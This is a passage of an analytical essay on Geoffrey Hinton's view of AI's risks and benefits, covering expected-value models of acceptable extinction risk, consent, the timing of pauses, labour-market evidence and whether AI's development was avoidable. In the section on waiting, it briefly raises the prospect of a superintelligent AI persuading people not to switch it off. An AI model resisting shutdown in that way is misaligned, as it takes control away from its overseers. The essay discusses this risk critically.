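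Hinton has been good at predicting what neural networks would eventually do but less reliable about when. The date he gave for AI to outdo radiologists was too early. In 2015 he correctly predicted that conversational programs were coming, but he later said that at the time he would have put a chatbot that could answer almost any question about 30 years away. This record supports taking him seriously when he says that AI will become much more intelligent than people. It gives less support to the ten-year span he accepted on Newsnight. *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2026) quotes him as saying of the world ten years from now, "We have no idea what's going to happen". His record also contains almost no evidence on whether a very capable system would turn on people, the question that accounts for most of the difference between his estimate and Huang's.

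## Whether the benefits could justify the risk

Suppose Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent is roughly right. Taking that risk would be absurd for a slightly better search engine, but perhaps not for an end to most diseases. How much risk is worth taking depends on how good life would be with AI and how good it would be without it.

### The break-even risk

Let U0 stand for the value of life without AI, U1 for the value of life with AI if people survive, and p for the probability that AI kills everyone. Extinction counts as zero. Developing AI gives a chance of 1 − p of getting U1 and a chance of p of getting nothing, so its expected value is (1 − p) × U1. Never developing it gives U0 for certain. The two choices are equally good when (1 − p) × U1 = U0, which makes the break-even risk

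p = 1 − U0/U1

Developing AI has the higher expected value if the real risk is below the break-even level. That level is 50 percent for an AI that would make life twice as good, and about 9 percent for one that would make it a tenth better.

In this example, U0 and U1 are measured on a scale where the average person consumes 1 unit of goods and services a year, and a year of life at that level is worth 5 units. A year of life is worth more than a year's spending because people would pay far more for food and shelter, if they had to, than they do now.

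The value of extra consumption is harder to estimate. Economists often assume that utility is logarithmic, which here makes a year of life worth 5 + ln c, where c is consumption. Each doubling of consumption then adds 0.69, whether for a billionaire or a farm labourer. If AI makes people ten times as rich, U1 is 5 + 2.3, or 7.3, and the break-even risk is 1 − 5/7.3, about 32 percent.

Extra wealth may matter less than that to people who are already comfortable. Suppose a year of life is worth 5 + 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption. Going from 1 unit of consumption to 2 adds 0.5, and going from 2 to 4 adds only 0.25. A tenfold rise from 1 unit raises U1 to 5.9, which makes the break-even risk about 15 percent. However rich people become, a year is never worth more than 6, so the break-even risk cannot exceed 1 − 5/6, or about 17 percent.

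If AI also doubles lifespans, each person gets twice as many years, each still worth 5.9. This raises U1 to 11.8 and the break-even risk to about 58 percent.

| What AI brings | Break-even risk if utility is 5 + ln c | Break-even risk if utility is 5 + 1 − 1/c |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the consumption | 32 percent | 15 percent |
| Unlimited consumption | Approaches 100 percent | 17 percent |
| Twice the lifespan, same consumption | 50 percent | 50 percent |
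| Ten times the consumption and twice the lifespan | 66 percent | 58 percent |

With logarithmic utility, the risk is worth taking anywhere in Hinton's range of 10 to 20 percent. If extra wealth matters less than logarithmic utility assumes and lives get no longer, the risk is worth taking at 10 percent but not at 20. If lifespans double, it is worth taking at either figure. Whether AI would lengthen lives therefore matters more than whether the risk is 10 or 20 percent. A risk worth taking can still turn out badly, so none of these results would make Hinton's remark false.

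The formula gives every survivor U1, but Hinton also fears a future in which people survive and society falls apart. Suppose survivors have an even chance of a life worth 5.9 a year and a life in a poor and divided society worth 4. The average is 4.95, less than the 5 they started with, so AI would not be worth developing even if it had no chance of killing anyone.

### Why longer lives count for more than wealth

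In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) worked through two fuller versions of this calculation. He valued a year of life in the US at about $250,000 and took average consumption to be about $40,000, so his scale starts at 6, rather than 5 as in the example above.

In Jones's simpler model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Jones says he made up the risk figures. Another year of AI is worth having as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times consumption, because at ten times, the 1 percent chance of losing it cancels out the 10 percent gain. As people get richer, their lives become worth more relative to their consumption, so eventually they should stop using AI.

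With logarithmic utility, people should stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich and have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If utility levels off as in the formula with 1/c, they should stop after four and a half years, 57 percent richer, having accepted a 4 percent chance. If AI is twice as dangerous, at 2 percent a year, they should never start. A 2 percent chance of losing something worth six times consumption is equivalent to losing 12 percent of consumption, more than the 10 percent gain. An error of one percentage point in the annual risk can therefore change the best choice from 40 years of AI to none.

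Jones's other model has a single risk of extinction at the moment people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and life expectancy is 100 years. With it, growth rises to 10 percent or consumption becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or halves, which doubles life expectancy to 200. He discounts the future by 1 percent a year. These are the highest risks worth accepting:

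| How fast extra wealth loses its value | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth, 200-year lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (almost logarithmic) | 35 percent | 57 percent | 93 percent | 95 percent |
| Faster (the formula with 1/c) | 4.9 percent | 29 percent | 7.1 percent | 30 percent |
| Faster still | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent | 2.6 percent | 27 percent |

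The 4.9 percent is well below the 15 percent in the worked example, mainly because people in Jones's model keep getting richer even without AI. If growth without AI were zero, his formula would give about 12 percent. An optimist who compares an AI future with the present, rather than with a future without AI, greatly overstates AI's value.

Longer lives make such a difference because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as extinction risk. Extinction takes away years of life, and better medicine adds them. Wealth can only make each year better, and there may be a limit to how good a year can get. In the worked example, unlimited wealth adds at most a fifth to the value of a life, while a second lifespan doubles it. Jones's increase is smaller, from 4.9 to 29 percent, because the extra century comes late and he discounts it.

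If utility levels off, the case for accepting Hinton's 10 to 20 percent risk depends almost entirely on medicine, where AI has not yet delivered its largest promised benefits. Those benefits would also have to be very large. Curing every cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy in a rich country, because most of the people saved would be old and would soon die of something else. Adding three years to an 80-year life justifies a risk of about 4 percent. Doubling lifespans would require a treatment for ageing.

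Even the 10 percent growth may come late. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that a fast tool does little for growth while people still have to do the slow steps around it. Those steps may not delay the dangers, because an attacker can break a whole chain by damaging one link.

### Superintelligence as a risky operation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has spent much of his career warning about human extinction, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he compares developing superintelligence to heart surgery on a patient who will die without it. He argues that a world without superintelligence is not a safe alternative for anyone alive now, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone will die eventually.

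He starts with life expectancy. The average person alive has about 40 years left. If superintelligence led to treatments that permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about another 1,400 years. With years of life in place of U0 and U1, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. Both figures are far above Hinton's range.

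The 97 percent figure assumes that 1,400 years of life are 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. In the worked example, 50 percent is the break-even risk for a doubled lifespan, so most people's break-even risk for longer life must be lower than the formula gives. Allowing for this lengthens some of the waits in Bostrom's models but doesn't change their general pattern.

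He also notes that one can read the risk as the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, a plan that killed 19 of every 20 people so that the survivors could live 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 70. Hardly anybody would accept that plan, which is a good reason not to judge superintelligence by life expectancy alone.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, thinks most people would reject even much smaller gambles. In *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he imagines asking the average person what chance of dying in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He doubts they would say 20 percent, or even 1 percent. He has no survey to show this, and a patient with months to live might answer differently from a healthy student. But if he is right, anyone who wants to act on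 Bostrom's figures must believe most people are mistaken about what is good for them.

### Future generations

Bostrom's paper counts only people alive now, and he says openly that he leaves an analysis including future people for another time. Extinction would also prevent every later life. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites an earlier estimate by Bostrom that 10,000 trillion more people could live on Earth, which is more than a million for each person alive today.

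The size of that number doesn't by itself lower the break-even risk. If AI would improve all those future lives as much as it improves present ones, U0 and U1 both become a million times larger and their ratio stays the same. The break-even risk falls only if future people would have got most of the benefits without AI.

Human researchers might well have made the same improvements without AI, only later. Suppose humanity has 10,000 years ahead of it. With AI, a year of life is worth 5.9 throughout. Without AI, it is worth 5 for the first century and 5.9 after that, once human researchers catch up. AI then brings the improvement forward by only 100 years out of 10,000, so the break-even risk falls from about 15 percent to about 0.15 percent. Jones likewise finds that if AI makes people infinitely rich but doesn't lengthen their lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as he gives the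 future more weight.

Even if humanity never developed AI, as Hinton's remark supposes, researchers would have thousands of years to make the discoveries without it, so they seem much more likely to make them late than never. If they never made them, future generations would miss out too, and the break-even risk would stay at 15 percent.

Jones gets the opposite result when AI lengthens lives. In one version, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk to over 90 percent, because every later generation also lives longer. This is a weak reply to people who worry about extinction. The model assumes that the death rate never falls without AI and that birth rates stay the same when AI lowers it, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. If people who lived for 200 years had fewer children and the population stayed the same size, the total number of years lived would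 not rise.

A better reply is that humanity might die out without AI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) considers humanity as a whole and finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be rational to take. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction, partly because AI might protect people from other dangers. Both figures are well below Hinton's range. Häggström adds that such a limit has to cover all of AI development, not just each new model, because 35 models with a 2 percent risk each would make extinction more likely than not.

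One critic, commenting on an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argued that if earlier generations had reasoned in the same way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse counting only living people as a complete view, but thinks it could be part of a better one. The 97 percent figure therefore applies only when future people are left out, and anyone who gives them even modest weight should accept a much lower risk.

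### People who never agreed

Häggström describes a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge as it starts to rise and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the driver, companies that develop frontier models have asked hardly any of the 8 billion people whose lives they may be risking.

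An expected value calculation can't settle this complaint. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, however good the odds are. The risk that the benefits would justify also varies greatly from person to person. Under the formula that values a year of life at 5 + 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of the average, a year is worth 2 for someone who consumes a quarter of the average. A tenfold rise in consumption makes it worth 5.6, so that person's break-even risk is 64 percent. For someone who consumes four times the average, the same rise increases the value of a year from 5.75 to 5.975, and the break-even risk is less than 4 percent.

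Jones argues that poor people have more reason to gamble than rich people, and Bostrom says much the same about the old and the sick. A healthy, well-paid engineer has less to gain from superintelligence than almost anyone, but risks as many years of life as other healthy people of the same age.

In medicine, consent means that each patient can say no. Häggström concedes that this rule can't apply to AI, because giving every person a veto would amount to a ban. He asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A minority would still have to share a risk they had voted against, though the same is true of many public decisions.

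Delay can also harm people who haven't consented to it. A healthy majority could vote to put off a treatment that a dying minority would risk everything for. Imposing delay isn't quite equivalent to imposing the risk from AI, since the illness threatens the patient whatever anyone decides, while an AI company would be creating a new danger.

Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. In response to a similar criticism, Bostrom said that a patient decides whether to have surgery but can still use an analysis of the odds. He added that imperfect processes will probably decide the matter for AI anyway. This defends the usefulness of his calculations but doesn't give a company permission to act on them.

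In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) show that competing firms may race towards human-level AI even when reaching it has negative expected value for them.

### Waiting instead of refusing

The break-even formula and Hinton's remark both compare developing AI with never developing it. Someone can think AI now would be better than never, and AI in ten years better still. Jones says his cutoffs apply only once people can't reduce the risk further, and that until then it may be best to wait. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added the option of a pause to Jones's model. In an August 2025 correction of the calculation, some pause is best in some cases.

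Bostrom's timing model compares what people gain and lose by waiting. Safety research cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year, but each year some people die who would otherwise have lived to benefit. The best moment to launch comes when another year would cost as much as it gained. These are some of his results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 5 percent | Best delay if it starts at 20 percent | Best delay if it starts at 50 percent |
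|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | None | None |
| 10 percent | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest worthwhile delays occur when the risk is large and safety research reduces it at a moderate pace. If the research achieves very little, waiting isn't worth it, and if it works very quickly, only a short wait is needed.

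These delays are probably too short. Bostrom models an average of 40 years left to live as a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 62 million a year, or only about 0.8 percent of the world's population. Because most people alive are still a long way from old age, far fewer would die during a short delay than the model assumes.

The difference in death rates changes the answer at the bottom of Hinton's range. Suppose the risk starts at 10 percent and falls by a tenth each year, so that the first year of waiting removes one percentage point. If 2.5 percent of people die during that year, waiting loses more lives than it is expected to save, and Bostrom's formula gives no delay. With a death rate of 0.8 percent, it gives a delay of more than four years. The death rate would rise slowly as today's population aged, so the model's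 2.5 percent becomes less wrong for very long delays.

Even an estimate of 62 million deaths a year overstates the harm of a short delay, because it assumes that superintelligence would stop every death on the day it arrived. Companies would still have to test and manufacture the treatments. But a delay would harm some people, such as someone with three years to live who needs a treatment that arrives in five.

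The timing of a pause may matter as much as its length. Bostrom suggests that companies move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligent work, then wait a few months or years before deploying it widely, because researchers would learn much more from the real system than from its weaker predecessors. This is sensible if researchers can contain the system while they study it. But if Hinton is right that a superintelligent AI could persuade people not to switch it off, the study period could be the most dangerous part of the plan.

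Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares developing AI at full speed with doing safety research first. His model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, it takes another 18 months to develop AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work. He puts the chance that people permanently lose control of AI along the way at 75 percent, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In his alternative, a company works only on safety research for up to a year, then follows its original development path.

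In Gan's model, the company can catch up on research with a smaller share of its computers because its computing power doubles every six months. If it starts a year late, it has four times the computing power it would have had starting on time, so it can do its planned research with an eighth of its computers instead of half. Suppose it uses the rest for safety research and leaves none for customers in the meantime. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received from AI over five years and all of the value they would have received over two.

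That is a very good trade if safety research works as well as Gan's model requires, but nobody has measured how much a month of research reduces the danger. If it is less than about 57 percent as productive as in Gan's main estimate, no plan can keep the monthly risk below his ceiling and also finish within a year of the original date. The model accounts for rival developers only through the deadline.

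People could also spend more on safety without waiting. American policymakers value a life at $10 million. Jones (2025) uses that figure in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* to calculate that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. In most of the cases he considers, this justifies spending at least 1 percent of national income a year on reducing the danger from AI, even if we give future generations no weight.

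Bostrom warns that a pause could easily go wrong in practice. Development could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips could keep improving, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended. A temporary ban could become permanent, and people would lose the benefits they had only meant to postpone. These are good reasons to prefer a pause with a clear purpose and a way of ending it. But AI at full speed and no AI at all are still not the only options, and at a risk of 10 to 20 percent, a delay that made AI safer, even slowly, would probably be better than either.

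## Whether abundance would be shared

A pause might make AI less dangerous, but it wouldn't determine who gets the money. In the November interview, Hinton feared "a huge gap between rich and poor", according to TechRadar. Even if AI systems did exactly what their owners asked and the economy grew faster than ever, most people could still be worse off than if nobody had built those systems.

### How the money would move

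In September 2025, Hinton told the Financial Times that "rich people are going to use AI to replace workers", and predicted that this would cause "massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*). He said a few people would get much richer and most would get poorer.

If AI can do the work of 80 of a call centre's 100 staff for a tenth of their wages, the owners save most of those 80 salaries. They keep the savings unless rivals force them to cut prices, though the AI's supplier also takes a share. The 80 workers look for other jobs, and if people from hundreds of call centres are looking at the same time, employers can offer them lower wages.

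People who lose their jobs also lose more than their pay. The economists Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann found in German survey data from the 1980s that unemployment lowered people's satisfaction with life by much more than the lost income could explain. It is less certain that this unhappiness would lead to "society being torn apart." Unemployment in Spain passed 26 percent in 2013, and the country held together, though most Spaniards still had work and could expect jobs to come back.

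When Bloomberg TV asked Hinton in October 2025 whether AI companies' investments could pay off without destroying jobs, he answered, "I believe that it can't." Ma (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments* that four of the companies were expected to spend $420 billion in the next financial year. That equals the pay of 7 million workers at $60,000 each. But about 160 million people work in the US, and AI that helped each of them produce an extra $2,600 a year would create the same value without replacing anyone. "Can't" is therefore too strong, though Hinton may be right that replacing workers is the easier way to profit, because the companies would otherwise have to capture nearly all of that extra value to recover their costs.

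He expects office work to suffer most. According to Ma, he told CNN in December 2025 that software projects would soon need very few people. *The 'godfather of AI' says the AI jobs wipeout is just beginning* (Baab, 2025) quotes an essay in which he wrote that AI would probably replace most "mundane, intellectual labor". He makes an exception for health care.

### A town that doubles its income

Here is an invented town of 100 people before and after AI, with prices unchanged:

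| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 workers who lose their jobs | £40,000 each | £10,000 each, in benefits |
| 60 workers who keep their jobs | £40,000 each | £30,000 each |
| 10 owners | £140,000 each | £790,000 each |
| Total income | £5 million | £10 million |
| Average income | £50,000 | £100,000 |
| Median income | £40,000 | £30,000 |

In a hypothetical town of 100 people, average income doubles while median income falls by a quarter. A politician could truthfully say that the town had never been richer, even though 90 residents would be poorer.

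The median can also mislead. If the 60 workers had kept their full wages, the median would have stayed at £40,000, even though 30 people had lost three quarters of their income. The logarithmic scale from the break-even calculation avoids this because it counts everyone's income, and it values each doubling equally. On that scale, the change in the table is about as bad as cutting every resident's income by a third.

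The town could also make up the workers' losses. Bringing all 90 workers back up to £40,000 would cost £1.5 million, or 23 percent of the owners' extra income, and the owners would still be far richer than before.

### What has happened to jobs so far

The best-known evidence comes from payroll records at ADP, the largest payroll company in the US. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI. After allowing for changes that affected whole firms, they found that by September 2025 employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen 16 percent relative to workers of the same age in less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers had held steady.

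Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, put the gap at 19 percent, up from 15 percent a year earlier on the same measure. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, young people's employment fell about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10 percent in the others. Relative to where each group started, employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than in the others (89 is 19 percent less than 110). Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. Base pay barely changed.

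Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates rather than AI, while other critics pointed to overhiring by technology firms, remote work and the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they excluded technology firms and accounted for interest rates and remote work, and that it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Their own caveats are more serious. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the figures monthly, attributes the declines before 2024 mainly to causes other than AI.

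Workers aged 22 to 25 are also a small group, holding 7.4 percent of the jobs in the dashboard's sample in November 2022. Even if all of them had worked in exposed occupations, a 19 percent shortfall would have come to only 1.4 percent of all jobs. That is serious for new graduates with debts, but it is far from mass unemployment.

Studies of new graduates appear to conflict. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that employment among graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI was initially down by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the household survey behind the official unemployment rate and found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026.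 Graduate unemployment also did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching for one added nearly two points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase.

Both results can be right. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed in the survey, but her lower pay appears in the Census figures. An effect limited to the most exposed degrees also looks smaller when economists study all graduates together.

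Official claims for unemployment benefit have a different limitation. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026, although claims from exposed workers with degrees rose after ChatGPT's release and stayed high. People generally need recent earnings to claim, so the figures leave out graduates who have never been hired and can miss the reduced hiring that the payroll study found.

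AI's effect on jobs has been milder outside the US. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used 154 million employment records from 41 countries to compare the foreign affiliates of companies that had adopted AI with similar affiliates of other companies. Junior staff became a smaller share of the workforce at the adopters' affiliates, mainly because those affiliates added senior staff. Total employment seems to have grown slightly.

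The evidence on wages is thinner, and some of it is alarming. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. They estimate that after 2023 real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in the occupations that use AI most, and by 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers. They found no measurable fall for top earners and no loss of jobs. Both work for Apollo, an investment firm, and their result is hard to reconcile with the payroll study's finding on base pay, so it needs confirming. If it holds up, the gap between rich and poor could grow without showing up in unemployment figures, because nearly everyone would still have work.

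Mass unemployment had not arrived by the autumn of 2026. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* reports that the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear link between AI use and employment in a 14 October analysis. But most of the data describe the effects of weaker systems. Fairlie and Wu quote Marc Andreessen's view that until December 2025 AI "was not actually good enough" to do the jobs that firms said they had cut because of it. If he is right, AI probably didn't cause much of the early decline in hiring, and economists have had less than a year to observe AI that could do those jobs.

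### New work and lower prices

For centuries, people have expected machines to end work. Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because she feared it would reduce her subjects to beggars, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* The article draws on *Messy Jobs*, a 2026 book by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, who argue that most jobs are bundles of tasks and that AI can take over one task without taking the job. Radiologists, whom Hinton wrongly expected AI to replace, are an example. When a machine makes one task cheaper, people also buy more of the whole service, so more workers are needed for the remaining tasks.

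Hinton told Bloomberg he wasn't sure that AI would create jobs as earlier technologies did. His doubt is reasonable. Power looms made cloth cheap, which created new jobs that the looms couldn't do, but a sufficiently general AI could also do the new jobs it created. New work helps people only if employers want to hire them for it at a decent wage. Once AI can do an hour's worth of bookkeeping for £2, employers have little reason to pay a human bookkeeper more than that, even if demand for bookkeeping grows. Customers may still pay extra for a human nurse or teacher, and physical work may take longer to automate, but those jobs would have to employ a lot of former bookkeepers.

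Falling prices could make up for lower wages. A worker in the invented town whose pay dropped from £40,000 to £30,000 would be no worse off if everything he bought cost 25 percent less. If AI halved the price of only the things it helped to make, half his spending would have to go on those things. Software and legal advice might well become that cheap, but rent probably wouldn't, because AI can't produce more land in the middle of a city and ten newly rich owners would be bidding for it. For someone whose income fell from £40,000 in wages to £10,000 in benefits, prices would have to fall by three quarters.

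### Ways of sharing the gains

Sam Altman has proposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost about $3 trillion, more than half of what the federal government now collects. An economy that really had doubled could afford this. Hinton told the Financial Times that a basic income "won't deal with human dignity", because people get a sense of worth from their jobs. The German data support him. His objection shows that a payment would be an incomplete remedy, but someone who has lost both salary and standing is still better off with the salary replaced.

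Shared ownership would give people a direct stake in the profits. A public fund could hold shares in AI companies and pay everyone a dividend, as Alaska has done with its oil money since 1982. Alaska's dividend has been between about $1,000 and $2,000 in most recent years, too little to live on. The larger difficulty is how the fund gets its shares. If it buys them at the market price after investors have recognised what AI is worth, it pays the existing owners for most of the gains it was meant to share. To avoid this, it would need to buy early, when the investment might still fail, or persuade a government to take the shares without paying full price.

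Taxing AI profits avoids that problem, but profits are easy to move. A company can assign its patents and software to a subsidiary in a country with low taxes and report much of its income there. Many countries also have no large AI company to tax, though the "we" in Hinton's remark presumably includes their people. A call-centre worker in Manila, for example, could lose her job to a program owned by a California company, and the tax would go to the US government, which has no obligation to spend any of it on her.

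All of these remedies also need governments willing to adopt them. Baab reports that Hinton complained that industry lobbyists and Donald Trump were trying to block any regulation of AI, which he called "crazy". Owners who have become much richer will have more money to spend on politics, while workers whom firms no longer need will be unable to threaten a strike, though they would still be able to vote.

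### Whose fault it would be

After predicting mass unemployment, Hinton added, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system." When Bloomberg asked whether he would go back in time and stop AI from being developed, he paused and said he didn't know. He said AI differed from nuclear weapons because it could do "tremendous good" in health care and education, and that the problem was how people organise society.

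That is a case for changing taxes now, but it doesn't refute the November remark, because the effects of AI will depend on the governments people actually have. A family that wins the lottery and breaks up fighting over the money would have been better off without the ticket, even though it could have divided the money fairly. Someone who thinks governments will probably fail to share the gains from AI can therefore blame the governments and still agree with Hinton.

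A bad distribution of wealth is a weaker reason than extinction for never developing AI, because it can be corrected later. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Many workers at the time might reasonably have wished that nobody had built the factories. Few of their descendants would agree, since wages later caught up. But wages caught up partly because the factories kept needing workers. If AI can eventually do nearly all the work, wages would not have that reason to recover, and any sharing would have to come through politics.

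## Whether AI could have been left undeveloped

Hinton told Bloomberg he didn't know whether he would go back in time and stop AI. He may never have had the power to stop it. In his November remark, he compared the actual world with one in which nobody ever developed AI, without saying who could have prevented its development.

### One scientist

In 2023 Hinton consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done his work. In December 2025 he told Zhao that without him AI might have arrived "a week or two" later. He contrasted himself with Newton and Einstein, without whom he thought science would have been delayed much longer.

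The history of backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors, mostly supports him. A cruder method would be to change one weight slightly, test the network again, keep the change if it helped, and move on to the next weight. Hinton explained to Ford in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) that backpropagation calculates the right change for every weight at once, which makes it about a billion times faster in a network with a billion weights. Today's AI would be impractical without it or something equally fast.

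The mathematics behind it is mainly the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676, according to *Backstory of backpropagation*. That history, *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) and Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) describe a long series of inventors:

| Date | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | Several control theorists | Derived the basic calculation for steering machines and processes |
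| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa | Described the efficient general method in a Finnish master's thesis that didn't mention neural networks |
| 1971 | Paul Werbos | Worked out the method, then struggled for about ten years to publish it |
| About 1981 | David Rumelhart | Reinvented it without knowing of the earlier work |
| 1985 | David Parker | Reinvented it again |
| 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams | Published the paper that made it popular |

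Hinton agrees with this account. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) quotes his 2020 reply to Schmidhuber: "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." He claims only to have shown that the method could learn something interesting. In his demonstration, a network was given the words "Charlotte" and "mother" and had to output "Victoria". It learned a set of features for each person in a family tree that let it find the right relative, though nobody had specified which facts about those people mattered.

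The same history makes "a week or two" look too short. Linnainmaa's thesis described the method 16 years before the famous paper, and Werbos couldn't get people interested in it. Hinton did nothing impressive with it in 1981, left it for another project, and only discovered how well it worked when he came back to it in 1984. Somebody else would probably have made the case for it within a few years.

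By the early 1990s most AI researchers had lost interest in neural networks again, because other methods did better on the small datasets they had. Two of Hinton's students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, revived interest in 2012 by winning ImageNet, a contest in which programs label photographs. With five guesses per photograph, their network missed the right label about 15 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the best rival program. Hinton told Ford that the whole field of computer vision switched to neural networks within two years.

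Other people were close behind. Hinton said the students had used mainly techniques from the laboratory of Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award with him and Bengio. In 2011 a Swiss group that included Schmidhuber had won a traffic sign recognition contest with a network trained on graphics chips. But some other early successes were also Hinton's. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh, he said two more of his students had beaten the existing technology for part of the speech recognition process in 2009. Without Hinton, several important results might therefore have been missing.

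Without Geoffrey Hinton, AI seems more likely to have been delayed by a few years than by a couple of weeks or forever. The profile *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* suggests that AI as we know it "may not exist" without him, but that is hard to believe because the method had so many inventors.

### Whether "somebody else would have done it" is an excuse

The excuse that someone else would have done the same thing shows that an act made little difference, but people can deserve blame for such acts. A man who buys a stolen bicycle can be blamed for it even if the next customer would have bought it. Hinton doesn't really need the excuse, because he also told Zhao that he had expected AI to be mainly good. Someone who builds a thing expecting it to kill people needs a much better defence than the fact that others were building it too.

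The excuse also works only for one person at a time. Hinton estimates that perhaps a hundred people worldwide were working on ideas like his 20 or 40 years ago. Each of them could have said that leaving would delay AI by only a week or two. If all hundred had left, the delay would have been far more than a hundred times as long, because nobody would have been there to take over.

They had no obvious reason to leave, though. The best demonstration of 1986 was about family trees, and Wright, who interviewed Hinton in 1983, doubts that even Hinton understood the full implications then. By the time many researchers were worried, hundreds of thousands of people were working on AI. In 1980 the sociologist David Collingridge described the general problem that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what it will do.

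### One company

Google initially held back its chatbots. Hinton told Zhao that it was the first company to build big chatbots and had them working well, but didn't release them, partly to avoid interfering with its search business. Google announced a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and didn't open one to the public until March 2023. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT and Microsoft had put a chatbot into its search engine, Bing. Hinton thought Google acted responsibly until Microsoft's move made it worry about its search business, according to The Week's profile *Geoffrey Hinton*. Google could therefore delay its own product for about three years, but it couldn't make its rivals do the same.

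Companies' choices also sped up AI development. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago notes that Google published the transformer, the network design behind modern chatbots, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. He adds that OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return, and he thinks decisions like these brought general AI decades closer. "Decades" seems too long, since several laboratories were already working on language models, but the decisions could easily have brought it a few years closer.

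### Humanity as a whole

Drago was replying to Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. Mechanize had argued that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses. It cited the Aztecs and the Spanish, who had both invented irrigation, street grids and currency even though they had been separated for 10,000 years. Drago answered that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport.

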